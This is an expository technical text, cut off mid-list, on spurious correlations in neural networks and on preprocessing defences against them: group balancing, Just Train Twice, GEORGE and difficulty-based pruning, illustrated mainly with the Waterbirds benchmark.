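# Data preprocessing as a defence against spurious correlations in neural networks

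## Spurious correlations and how reliance on them is measured

Training a neural network to classify images or texts adjusts its parameters until its outputs match the labels on the training examples. Any property of the inputs that helps with the match can become part of the learned rule, even if it has nothing to do with the task. A spurious correlation is a link in the training data between such a property and the label, where the property does not determine the label. When the link no longer holds in later use, a network that relies on it makes wrong predictions. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes networks trained to recognise pneumonia that relied on metal tokens in chest X-rays from different hospitals and missed the signs of the disease.

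One way to prevent a neural network from relying on spurious correlations is to change the data before training. Judging whether the change worked requires some terminology and two measurements, which are usually introduced with Waterbirds, a small dataset of bird images.

### The Waterbirds dataset

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset to study how much image classifiers depend on backgrounds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds appear on land.

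The bird is the core feature, the property of the input that determines the label. The background is the spurious feature: it goes with the label in the training data without determining it. A group consists of all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature, so two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. A group label is an annotation that says which group an example belongs to. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, list the group sizes for the 4,795 training images:

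| | Land background | Water background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |
| Total | 3,554 | 1,241 | 4,795 |

In the terms of *Just Train Twice* (2021), a paper on the same problem, the waterbirds on land and the landbirds on water are the minority groups. They have far fewer examples than the average group, and in both of them the background points to the wrong label. (Anyone who checks these counts against Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, will find the names of the birds and of the backgrounds swapped in their table. The smallest group is the 56 waterbirds on land, as Sagawa and colleagues confirm.)

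Standard training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation or ERM, picks the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of training examples, f(xᵢ) is the network's output for input xᵢ, yᵢ is the correct label, and the loss ℓ grows as the output departs from the label. The formula does not use group labels and weights every image equally, so the 56 waterbirds on land account for 1.2% of the terms in the average.

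### Worst-group accuracy

A classifier that looks only at the background, answering "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land, correctly labels all 3,498 landbirds on land and all 1,057 waterbirds on water in the training set. Its average accuracy is therefore 95.0% (4,555 of 4,795 images), although its accuracy is 0% on both waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. The average is high because these two groups contain only 240 images, or 5% of the data.

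Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of a model's accuracies on the separate groups:

worst-group accuracy = min over y and a of P(prediction is correct | label y, spurious feature a)

The background-only classifier has a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Measuring worst-group accuracy requires enough test images in every group, so Sagawa and colleagues divided each class in the test set evenly between the two backgrounds. This gives 642 waterbirds on land, compared with about 67 if the test set had kept the training proportions. With this even split, the background-only classifier would score 50% if every test image counted equally. Sagawa and colleagues therefore compute average accuracy by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training set, which gives the classifier 95%.

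Real networks rely partly on the bird and partly on the background. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a common image network that had already been trained on other images. It reached 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy, so it used the birds to some extent. In another run, they stopped after one pass through the data, and accuracy was 93.8% on average and 6.7% in the worst group, close to what the background alone would give.

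The fully trained network had classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. Idrissi and colleagues used an artificial dataset that helps explain how it could still fail on two in five test images from its worst group. Each input contained a core feature, a spurious feature scaled so that the model would learn it faster, and 1,200 columns of random noise. Standard training produced a model that used the spurious feature for the majority examples and memorised the minority examples by their noise. This memorisation didn't help on test data, because each new example has different noise.

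Worst-group accuracy under standard training also depends heavily on the training settings. Idrissi and colleagues obtained 85.5% on Waterbirds, without changing the data or the loss, by choosing the learning rate, stopping point and other settings according to worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. A cleaning method that reaches 85% would be 25 points above the 60.0% reported by Sagawa and colleagues but slightly below this tuned baseline, so any reported gain has to be accompanied by the baseline it was measured against.

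Worst-group accuracy covers only annotated groups, so a model can score well on all four Waterbirds groups and still depend on some other cue. Ye and colleagues also question the goal of raising worst-group accuracy, because many methods that do so lower average accuracy, and context such as the grass around a cow is sometimes useful evidence.

### Bias level

Worst-group accuracy describes a trained model. To describe the dataset, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, define a bias level:

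bias level = max over y and a of P(a | y) / P(a)

The ratio is the frequency of the spurious feature a within class y divided by its frequency in the whole dataset. If the feature is equally common in every class, all the ratios are 1 and the feature carries no information about the label.

Suppose Waterbirds had equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, still with 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds on water. Then P(water | waterbird) = 0.95 and P(water) = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5, so the bias level would be 0.95/0.5 = 1.9.

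The actual training set has more than three landbirds for every waterbird, so water backgrounds are scarcer, with P(water) = 1,241/4,795 = 0.259. This gives a bias level of 0.950/0.259 = 3.67, the figure that Dharmasiri and colleagues report. The class imbalance alone nearly doubles the bias level, since the rule linking birds to backgrounds is the same in both cases. The bias level also depends on the number of classes. It cannot exceed 2 with two equally large classes, but it reaches 10.38 in a dataset of coloured digits with ten classes. Bias levels are therefore best used to compare a dataset before and after cleaning, with the class proportions held fixed.

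### Why networks take the easy cue

The bird predicts the label better than the background does, so a network could in principle ignore the background. But neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complex ones (simplicity bias), and water is a simpler pattern than the features that distinguish a gull from a crow.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues that shows how strong this tendency can be. Each input combined a handwritten digit with a small photograph. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 always came with a truck, so either half was enough for perfect accuracy. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change their predictions. Using larger networks, regularisation, adversarial training or ensembles did not change this result. The 2026 paper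 adds that the top-ranked features inside such networks do respond to the photograph. A network may therefore contain a feature that it does not use in its predictions. LaBonte and colleagues describe a similar hypothesis for spurious correlations in general, in which standard training learns the core features but gives the spurious ones too much weight in the last layer.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, in which a learner minimises the combined length of its rule and a description of whatever the rule fails to predict. On this account, more data helps only if it contains enough exceptions to justify a more complex rule. In Waterbirds, "go by the background" is a short rule with 240 exceptions. Ten times as many images in the same proportions would contain 2,400 exceptions, and at some point a longer rule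 about birds would give a shorter total description. If every waterbird appeared on water and every landbird on land, there would be no exceptions, and no amount of data would make the learner switch rules. In the paper's experiments on a partly synthetic benchmark, networks followed the predicted sequence of features.

Simplicity bias can help or harm, depending on the strength of the spurious cue as well as its frequency. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent, the classic training algorithm, with a newer one called Muon on digit images that carry a spurious pixel. While the pixel was faint, the digit was the more dominant feature, so gradient descent's preference for the dominant feature helped. Once the pixel was bright enough, that preference became a disadvantage, and Muon, which learned both features at the same time, did better.

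### A condition on the cue and the data

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, put strength and frequency into one inequality. The spurious feature dominates early training when

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

Here, α is the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label, which is 4,555/4,795 = 0.95 for Waterbirds. The positive numbers β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features. A feature's strength is how strongly training on one example shifts the network's output on others through that feature. The factor 2α − 1 is the share of agreeing examples minus the share of conflicting ones. It appears because each conflicting example cancels the effect of an agreeing one. In a dataset with two equally large classes and the same α in each, this factor also equals the bias level minus 1.

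The inequality comes from a comparison of speeds. Write the label y and the spurious feature a as +1 or −1. At the start of training, the core feature moves the network's output towards y at the rate β_c/2, and the spurious feature moves it towards a at the rate β_s(2α − 1)/2. For a majority example a equals y, and both movements lead towards the correct answer. For a minority example they oppose each other, and the net movement towards the correct answer is

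[β_c − β_s(2α − 1)]/2

which is negative exactly when the condition holds. For an initial period the loss on majority examples then lies below log 2, the loss of an undecided guess between two classes, while the loss on minority examples lies above it.

If a cue is twice as strong as the core feature, with β_s = 2 and β_c = 1, then at α = 0.95 the left side is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 and the condition holds easily. At α = 0.75 the two sides are equal. At α = 0.5 the left side is zero however strong the cue is, so the condition cannot hold, because β_c is positive. But if β_s is ten times β_c, the condition holds until α falls to 0.55, so a dataset that looks nearly balanced could still favour the spurious feature.

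Fazla and Hashemi prove the result for an idealised network that is infinitely wide and processes the core and spurious features with separate parameters. Both features have the same strength in every example. In a second version the strengths vary, which helps explain why the network learns some minority examples early and others late. The theorem concerns the start of training and does not determine how the finished network will behave. Nobody knows β_s and β_c for a real photograph, and Fazla and Hashemi treat them as unknowns.

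Their experiments agree with the general picture. When they trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and tested it on whole images, birds alone and backgrounds alone, its response to the backgrounds settled much sooner than its response to the birds. They also trained a linear model on artificial data and report that the behaviour of the loss on minority examples changes where the condition predicts. This second experiment supports the trade-off between strength and balance better than it supports the exact formula, because β_s and β_c are the sizes of the inputs in the linear model and affect the speed of learning through their squares. The theorem's own boundary would therefore lie at β_s²(2α − 1) = β_c².

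### Other benchmark datasets

Three more datasets are common in this research. CelebA contains celebrity portraits, and the task is to recognise blond hair. Gender is the spurious feature because few of the blond people are men. MultiNLI contains sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" and "nothing" are the spurious feature because they appear more often in contradicting pairs. In UrbanCars, the task is to classify a car as an urban or a country model, and the spurious feature is the background, an accompanying object or, in the hardest version, both.

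| Dataset | Training examples | Smallest group | Bias level | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 | 3.67 | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 | 1.62 | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 | 2.28 | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| UrbanCars | 8,000 | 200 | 1.90 | 83.3% | 66.0% |

The bias levels come from Dharmasiri and colleagues. The accuracies are for standard training and come from Fazla and Hashemi for UrbanCars and from Sagawa and colleagues for the other datasets, so small differences between rows mean little. CelebA has both the lowest bias level in the table and the lowest worst-group accuracy, which is a reason not to infer a model's behaviour from a dataset statistic. The MultiNLI figure also needs care, because negation words appear in only 7% of the pairs. A classifier that answered "contradiction" for those pairs and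 "entailment" for the rest would be right 38% of the time, barely above chance for three classes. On Waterbirds, a classifier that used only the background would be right 95% of the time.

### Kinds of preprocessing

Preprocessing changes the training data and can leave the training procedure as it is. The least selective method is to balance the groups, for instance by subsampling, which discards examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. A more selective method removes individual examples, often using a difficulty score, a measure of how hard each one is for a model. Developers can also keep the examples but edit the spurious cue out of them, for instance by masking the background behind a bird. Or they can add new examples in which the cue would lead a model to the wrong label, such as pictures of ducks in forests. Preprocessing for language models is often done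 at the fine-tuning stage, where a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller set of texts and can rewrite those texts first.

In terms of the inequality, balancing and added counterexamples bring α closer to 0.5, and editing reduces β_s.

Other methods keep the dataset and change what training minimises. The best known is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues studied on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. It replaces the average loss over all examples with the largest of the average losses in the separate groups:

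minimise over θ: max over g of (average loss on group g)

where θ stands for the network's parameters and g runs over the groups. All 3,498 landbirds on land stay in the training set, but they no longer drown out the 56 waterbirds on land. Dharmasiri and colleagues call the two approaches data interventions and model interventions. The border between them is blurred in places. Drawing the examples of a rare group more often has the same average effect on training as giving them more weight in the loss, and some methods retrain just the last layer of a finished network on balanced data. Still, the distinction has a practical side. A new objective has to go into the code of everyone who trains a model, whereas a cleaned dataset works with ordinary training and, as Fazla and Hashemi point out, can be reused without repeating the expensive work of producing it.

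## Balancing groups in the training data

If the four groups in Waterbirds had the same number of images, half the waterbirds and half the landbirds would appear on water, and the background would no longer predict the label (a bias level of 1 and α = 0.5). A developer who knows the group of every example can achieve this by discarding, repeating or weighting examples.

### Subsampling, oversampling and reweighting

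Subsampling cuts every group down to the size of the smallest one. Let D_g be the set of training examples in group g. The developer draws the same number m of examples at random from each D_g and trains on the union of these draws:

D_bal = ⋃ S_g over all groups g, where S_g ⊂ D_g and |S_g| = m = min over g of |D_g|

The smallest group in Waterbirds, waterbirds on land, has 56 images, so a balanced set of all four groups has 224 of the 4,795 images (4.7%). It keeps only 56 of the 3,498 landbirds on land. Balancing reduces CelebA to 5,548 of 162,770 images (3.4%) and MultiNLI to 9,126 of 206,175 sentence pairs (4.4%).

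Cutting every group to the size of the smallest discards rapidly more data as the number of cues grows. Suppose a dataset has two classes of 4,000 images and two independent binary cues that each agree with the label 95% of the time. Both cues conflict with the label in only 0.25% of the images, which is 10 per class. The classes and cues define eight groups, so keeping 10 images from each leaves 80 of the 8,000.

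Oversampling keeps every image and shows the rare ones more often. At each draw, the training program picks one of the K groups with equal probability and then picks an example from that group, which stays available for later draws. An example in a group of size n_g is drawn with probability 1/(K·n_g), which is 1/224 for a waterbird on land and 1/13,992 for a landbird on land. In 4,795 draws, the length of one ordinary pass through the data, each waterbird on land appears about 21 times on average, while each landbird on land appears about once every three passes.

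Reweighting uses every example equally often and multiplies its loss by the inverse of its group's share of the data, p̂_g = n_g/n:

(1/n) Σ (1/p̂_g) ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The weight is 85.6 for a waterbird on land and 1.37 for a landbird on land. The sum works out as the four groups' average losses added together, whereas group DRO minimises the largest of the four. Oversampling and reweighting both give a waterbird on land about 62 times the influence of a landbird on land. (The names vary from paper to paper. Some call oversampling "upsampling", and others call it "reweighting".)

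### How well balancing worked on the benchmarks

In 2021, Idrissi and colleagues compared these simple methods with more elaborate ones. They trained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and the language model BERT on MultiNLI and CivilComments. In CivilComments, a model has to classify online comments as toxic or not, and the spurious feature is the mention of a demographic group, such as women or Muslims. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, ran each five times, and kept the combination with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels.

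They also tested class balancing, which equalises the numbers of waterbirds and landbirds regardless of background and so needs no group labels for the training set. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
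| Just Train Twice | No | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Class oversampling | No | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Class subsampling | No | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Group oversampling | Yes | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group subsampling beat the tuned baseline by 3.6 points on Waterbirds and 10.5 points on CivilComments. Among the three methods that use group labels in training, the only statistically significant difference was on MultiNLI, where group DRO was more than eight points ahead. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that balancing hurts more than it helps there because it discards most of the data to remove a mild correlation.

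Subsampling was also faster than group DRO, taking a median of 5 minutes per pass through the data instead of 39. It was more stable than group oversampling too. When the researchers switched off early stopping and kept the penalty on large parameters weak, subsampling lost 1.5 points on average, compared with 12 for group oversampling.

Group labels mattered most for choosing the settings. Every method, including those that never use group labels in training, did at least 10 points worse when settings were chosen by average accuracy on the validation set. So developers who don't annotate the training set still have a reason to annotate a smaller validation set.

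### Why a large network can fit reweighted data and keep the cue

*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) explains why subsampling and oversampling differ in their sensitivity to regularisation. Reweighting raises the penalty for misclassifying a waterbird on land. But once the network classifies every training image correctly and with confidence, all the losses are close to zero, and multiplying a loss by 85.6 still leaves it close to zero.

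Sagawa and colleagues varied the size of the model in their experiments. On CelebA, they used reweighting to train versions of a small ResNet with different widths. The narrowest version could not fit all the training images and had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. As the networks grew wide enough to fit all the images, that error rose above 60%, although the average error fell. On Waterbirds, they trained linear classifiers on random combinations of a fixed network's features. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, with 90 combinations, while models large enough to reach zero training error had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%.

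If some boundary separates all the training examples, a linear classifier trained with logistic loss and no regularisation converges to the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. This definition does not involve the weights 1/p̂_g, so standard training and reweighted training converge to the same classifier, however large the weights are.

It remains to explain why this classifier uses the background. The maximum-margin classifier is also the one that fits all the examples with the smallest parameters. Sagawa and colleagues analysed a linear model which, like the one that Idrissi and colleagues trained on artificial data, can memorise exceptions by their noise. Each memorised example adds to the size of the parameters w. The analysis gives two bounds:

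using the spurious feature alone: ‖w‖² can be as low as γ₁² + γ₂·n_min/σ²

using the core feature alone: ‖w‖² is at least γ₃·n/σ²

Here n_min is the number of minority examples, n is the total number of examples, σ² measures the size of the noise and the γs are constants. A classifier that uses the spurious feature has to memorise only the minority examples. In this model the core feature is less clear than the spurious one, so a classifier that uses the core feature has to memorise a fixed share of the whole dataset.

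Suppose a rule that uses only the bird is wrong for 10% of the Waterbirds images. Fitting the full training set with this rule requires memorising about 480 images, compared with 240 for a rule that uses only the background. Reweighting doesn't change either number. In the balanced set of 224 images, the bird rule has about 22 exceptions and the background rule has 112, so the preference for less memorisation now favours the bird rule.

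With subsampling, larger models had lower worst-group and average errors. A wide network trained on a balanced subsample containing 3.4% of CelebA had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small network trained on all the data with reweighting had a worst-group error of 25.6% and an average error of 11.3%.

The theorem applies when there are at least 2,000 majority examples for each minority example, a more extreme imbalance than in any of the benchmarks, though the paper's simulations show the same pattern at nine to one. The theorem also describes the end result of training, but a developer can stop earlier. In the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, the best oversampling run on Waterbirds stopped after three passes. By then the network had trained on each waterbird on land about 64 times but on only about 64% of the landbirds on land, so oversampling with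 early stopping is partly a form of subsampling.

### Why discarding data can improve the boundary

Throwing away 95% of a dataset can help, although learning theory usually predicts lower error from more data. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) offers a geometric explanation based on the most extreme examples in each group, which does not depend on memorisation.

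Consider two classes on a line, with the same bell-shaped distribution around −μ and +μ. The threshold that treats both classes equally well is 0. The maximum-margin threshold lies halfway between the highest example of the lower class and the lowest example of the upper class. A larger sample tends to contain more extreme values, so the bigger class reaches further towards the middle and pushes the threshold into the smaller class's territory. If the lower class has p examples and the upper class has m, the threshold is approximately

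½[U(p) − U(m)]

where U(n) is the value above its mean that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/n. With p = 3,498 and m = 56, the normal distribution gives U(p) = 3.44 and U(m) = 2.10 standard deviations, and the threshold is off by about 0.67 standard deviations. After subsampling, both classes have 56 examples and the expected shift is zero.

This depends on the tails of the distribution. If the values were spread evenly over a fixed interval, both classes would soon have examples near its ends, and discarding data would not help.

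Imbalance between groups tilts the decision boundary. Chaudhuri and colleagues place the four groups in a plane, with the core feature along one axis and the spurious feature along the other. Waterbirds on water form a large cloud of points, and waterbirds on land form a small one. When the large cloud's radius exceeds the small cloud's radius by more than the distance between their centres, the large cloud encloses the small one. The waterbirds on land then have no effect on the boundary, and the classifier converges to the one it would have learned without any minority examples. Equal group sizes give clouds of equal radius, so the minority examples affect the boundary again.

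Chaudhuri and colleagues tested this on networks already fine-tuned on Waterbirds and CelebA. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. When they reduced each image's features to the four directions with the most variation, the gains were almost the same (66% to 89%, and 40% to 83%). A linear classifier with four inputs has too few parameters to memorise thousands of images, so memorisation in the last layer probably doesn't explain these gains. The features did have tails, as the theory requires, but the researchers conclude only that the mechanism might contribute to the success of subsampling.

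### Class balancing during fine-tuning

In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) show that class balancing, which is appealing because class labels are always available, can fail to improve worst-group accuracy or even lower it. They fine-tuned ConvNeXt-V2, a newer image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on CivilComments. They used standard settings and trained until the networks had almost completely fitted the data.

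On CelebA and CivilComments, oversampling or reweighting the smaller class improved worst-group accuracy at first, but as training continued, that accuracy collapsed to a level no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting on the smallest group within the smaller class, which in CelebA is the 1,387 images of blond men. With class oversampling, each of these images appears about 67 times in 20 passes, compared with about 12 times for an image of someone who is not blond. Well-tuned early stopping seems to prevent the collapse, which may be why Idrissi and colleagues, who tuned extensively, got good results with class oversampling.

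Class subsampling can discard many of the examples that contradict the spurious cue, which is a different weakness. In Waterbirds, cutting the landbirds from 3,682 to 1,113 equalises the classes but reduces the landbirds on water from 184 to about 56, and 95% of each class still appears on the matching background. In CelebA, the scarce group belongs to the smaller class, so subsampling keeps all the blond men and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%. Worst-group accuracy fell on Waterbirds and rose on CelebA. Idrissi and colleagues had earlier advised against class subsampling altogether, but the later result suggests first checking whether the larger class contains a small minority group.

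LaBonte and colleagues also propose a compromise that discards part of the larger class, for instance until the ratio is 2:1, and makes up the remaining difference by oversampling. This mixture had higher worst-group accuracy than all three class-balancing methods on Waterbirds (81.1%) and CivilComments (77.6%). On CelebA, plain subsampling was best, with 74.1%.

Their experiments also qualify the earlier finding about large models. Among pretrained networks with 3 million to about 100 million parameters, larger ones generally had better worst-group accuracy, provided the classes were suitably balanced. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the improvement continued well past the size at which the networks fitted every training example. The paper does not establish the reason, but suggests that the core features may be clear enough, relative to the spurious ones, for size to be harmless. That would fit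 the memorisation argument, because a network that classifies by the bird itself would have few exceptions to memorise.

### Merged hospital datasets

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, studied a correlation that arises naturally when chest X-rays from two hospitals are merged. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of images in one of their four datasets and 1.3% in another, so in the merged data the hospital predicts the disease. A network could also recognise the hospital easily, telling certain pairs of datasets apart with 99.6% accuracy from a patch of 8 × 8 pixels.

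Compton and colleagues compared networks trained on one hospital's data with networks trained on two hospitals' data, for 108 combinations of datasets and diagnoses. The groups were the patients with and without the disease at each of the two hospitals. Adding the second hospital's data lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 cases (43%), even though the test data came from both hospitals. In 37 of these 47 cases, accuracy rose in the groups where the hospital was evidence for the correct diagnosis and fell in the others, as would happen if the networks relied on the hospital to predict the diagnosis.

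They then balanced the merged data by discarding images, mostly of healthy patients, from the hospital with the lower disease rate until the two rates were equal. For the two pneumonia rates above, this removes about 91,000 of the second dataset's 113,000 images.

| Effect of the second hospital before balancing | Cases | Effect of balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Lower worst-group accuracy | 47 | Better than the unbalanced merger in 45 cases; in 33 of these, also better than one hospital alone |
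| Higher worst-group accuracy | 61 | Worse than the unbalanced merger in 26 cases |

Balancing fixed most of the harmful mergers but worsened many of the useful ones. Part of the damage came from the loss of data. When the researchers kept the training set the same size, worst-group accuracy dropped in 16% of tasks instead of 27%.

The remaining failures occur because balancing makes hospital and disease independent in the dataset as a whole, but not necessarily once the image is given. Suppose a hazy patch can come from either a disease or a particular scanner. Even if both hospitals have equal disease rates, the patch is weaker evidence of disease at the hospital with that scanner, so a network can still improve its predictions by using signs of the hospital.

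These results are weaker evidence about full group balancing than the counts suggest. Compton and colleagues equalised disease rates between hospitals, so patients with pneumonia remained a small minority at both. They also chose when to stop training without looking at the groups. Median worst-group accuracy was only 36% for an enlarged heart and 16% for pneumonia, so many of the models that improved were still too inaccurate to use.

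### Balancing without group labels

Balancing groups by background requires someone to suspect that the background is a spurious cue and then label it in every image. Several methods therefore try to find the minority examples automatically, from how an ordinary network behaves on them.

*Just Train Twice* proposes the simplest procedure:

1. Train a network in the standard way for a limited number of passes, T.
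2. Collect all the training examples that it misclassifies in an error set.
3. Build a new training set that contains each example in the error set λ times and every other example once.
4. Train a second network on this set in the standard way.

Just Train Twice trains a network briefly, then trains a second one that gives more weight to the examples the first got wrong. The first network should have learned the background rule but not its exceptions, so its mistakes should include most of the minority examples. Compared with standard training, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. Group DRO, which used group labels for the whole training set, reached 91.4% and 88.9%. On average across four datasets, Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap between standard training and group DRO.

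The error set for Waterbirds caught 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but most of it consisted of something else:

| Group | Share of training set | Share of error set |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 1% | 19% |
| Landbirds on water | 4% | 27% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22% | 53% |
| Landbirds on land | 73% | 1% |

More than half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, for which the background gives the right answer. The first network probably misses them because waterbirds of any kind are the rarer class. They turn out to be useful, since removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every example in the error set with a random one from the same group made almost no difference (86.0%). Just Train Twice therefore seems to work as an approximate way of balancing both classes and groups, and it hardly matters which individual images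 it picks. (Balanced subsets chosen in other ways can still differ in robustness.)

The gains look smaller against a stronger baseline. In the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, Just Train Twice matched standard training on Waterbirds, fell four points behind it on CelebA, and kept a clear lead only on CivilComments. Class oversampling, which requires no first network, had a higher average than Just Train Twice.

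GEORGE, the method of *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), finds groups using the network's internal representations instead of its mistakes. It trains a standard network, clusters the representations within each class, and treats each cluster as an annotated group. Group DRO then trains a second network on the clusters, so that a small cluster, such as waterbirds on land, counts as much as a large one. The clusters could also serve as group labels for subsampling. GEORGE reached a worst-group accuracy of 76.2% on Waterbirds and 52.4% on CelebA, about four to five points above the figures for standard training in *Just Train Twice* but far below the accuracy possible with group labels.

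Both methods assume that minority examples are hard to learn and that this difficulty can be detected in an ordinary network. Just Train Twice uses the network's misclassifications to identify these examples, while GEORGE uses clusters in the network's feature space. GEORGE therefore works only if the subclasses on which the network performs poorly are separate from the rest of their class.

In Just Train Twice, the error set empties if the first stage runs too long, because the network memorises the exceptions to the spurious correlation. In *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, Li, Liu and Hu (2023) measured the effect on Waterbirds with a variant that keeps training the same network in the second stage. Extending the first stage from 80 to 120 passes through the data lowered worst-group accuracy from 82.2% to 68.9%.

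Their remedy is to make the first network worse at learning exceptions. They add an adjustable term bᵢ to the network's output for each training example:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ) + λbᵢ, yᵢ)

Here λ is the strength of the added term, not the number of copies as in Just Train Twice. If the network is slow to learn an example, bᵢ soon supplies the right answer, so training does little to make the network learn it. After the first stage, the researchers drop these terms and collect the network's mistakes as before. With λ = 50, the same extension from 80 to 120 passes lowered the score by less than two points. In their own runs, with settings chosen using group labels, the method reached 89.2% on Waterbirds and 83.5% on CelebA, compared with 86.8% and 78.7% for Just Train Twice.

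In other datasets the assumption may fail from the start. Just Train Twice assumes that worst-group accuracy is lowest early on and improves with training. LaBonte and colleagues saw the opposite in their collapsing runs on CelebA and CivilComments, and conclude that the premise may hold only with suitable class balancing. Examples can also be hard for reasons unrelated to a spurious feature. A landbird mislabelled as a waterbird is likely to end up in the error set, and the second network then trains on it λ times, as it would on a poisoned example planted by an attacker.

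These methods still need group labels to choose T, λ and the other settings. In *Just Train Twice*, when the settings are chosen by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy drops to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. The number of labels can be small, though, since 119 annotated validation images were enough to keep worst-group accuracy at 86.9% on Waterbirds.

Li and colleagues tried to avoid using group labels by stopping training when the network's accuracies on the separate classes were closest to each other. With this rule, their method lost almost nothing on Waterbirds (89.1%) and about three points on CelebA (80.1%). However, equal class accuracies do not guarantee equal group accuracies. The background-only classifier is right for 95% of the waterbirds and 95% of the landbirds in the Waterbirds training set, so it satisfies the rule perfectly, but its worst-group accuracy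 is 0%. The benchmark's validation set also helped the method on Waterbirds, because it already divides each class almost evenly between the two backgrounds, and a developer who does not know the groups would not have such a set.

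## Removing individual training examples

Subsampling randomly chooses which images of a large group to keep. But two images from the same group can differ greatly in how strongly they lead a network to rely on the background. If a developer could find the few images that contribute most to this reliance, removing them would discard far less data than balancing the groups. Researchers disagree on whether to look for these images among the examples that are easy for a network or those that are hard.

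### Difficulty scores

A difficulty score measures how hard a model finds each training example. One of the most common is EL2N (error L2-norm), which Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, introduced as a way to shrink datasets:

EL2N(x, y) = E ‖p(x) − y‖₂

Here p(x) is the list of probabilities the network gives each class after a few passes through the training data, and y is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The bars mean the Euclidean length of the difference between the two lists, and E is the average over several training runs with different random starting points.

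Suppose a network gives a waterbird image a probability of 0.9 for "waterbird" and 0.1 for "landbird". The difference from the label (1, 0) is (−0.1, 0.1), so the score is √(0.01 + 0.01) = 0.14. If the network gives "waterbird" only 0.2, the score is √(0.64 + 0.64) = 1.13. With two classes, the score is always √2 times the probability of the wrong class, so it lies between 0 and 1.41.

The score approximates the length of an example's gradient, which determines how the example changes the network's parameters. Removing an example from a single training step can change the loss on any other example by at most a constant times this length. An example with a low score therefore has little influence at that point in training, but a high score doesn't guarantee a large influence, because the gradients of different examples can cancel out.

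Paul and colleagues discarded the lowest-scoring half of CIFAR-10, a dataset of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, and test accuracy rose slightly. They also found that removing the examples with the very highest scores can help, especially when some labels are wrong. (Developers also remove outliers in case an attacker planted them.) Paul and colleagues' experiments measured average accuracy, so they don't show how such pruning affects a minority group.

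### Removing the easiest examples

AFLite, an early method of filtering out spurious correlations, also removes easy examples. Its premise is that if a very simple classifier can guess an example's label, the example probably contains a superficial clue. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, describe the procedure:

1. Train a language model on a small part of the data and use it to turn every remaining example into a list of features.
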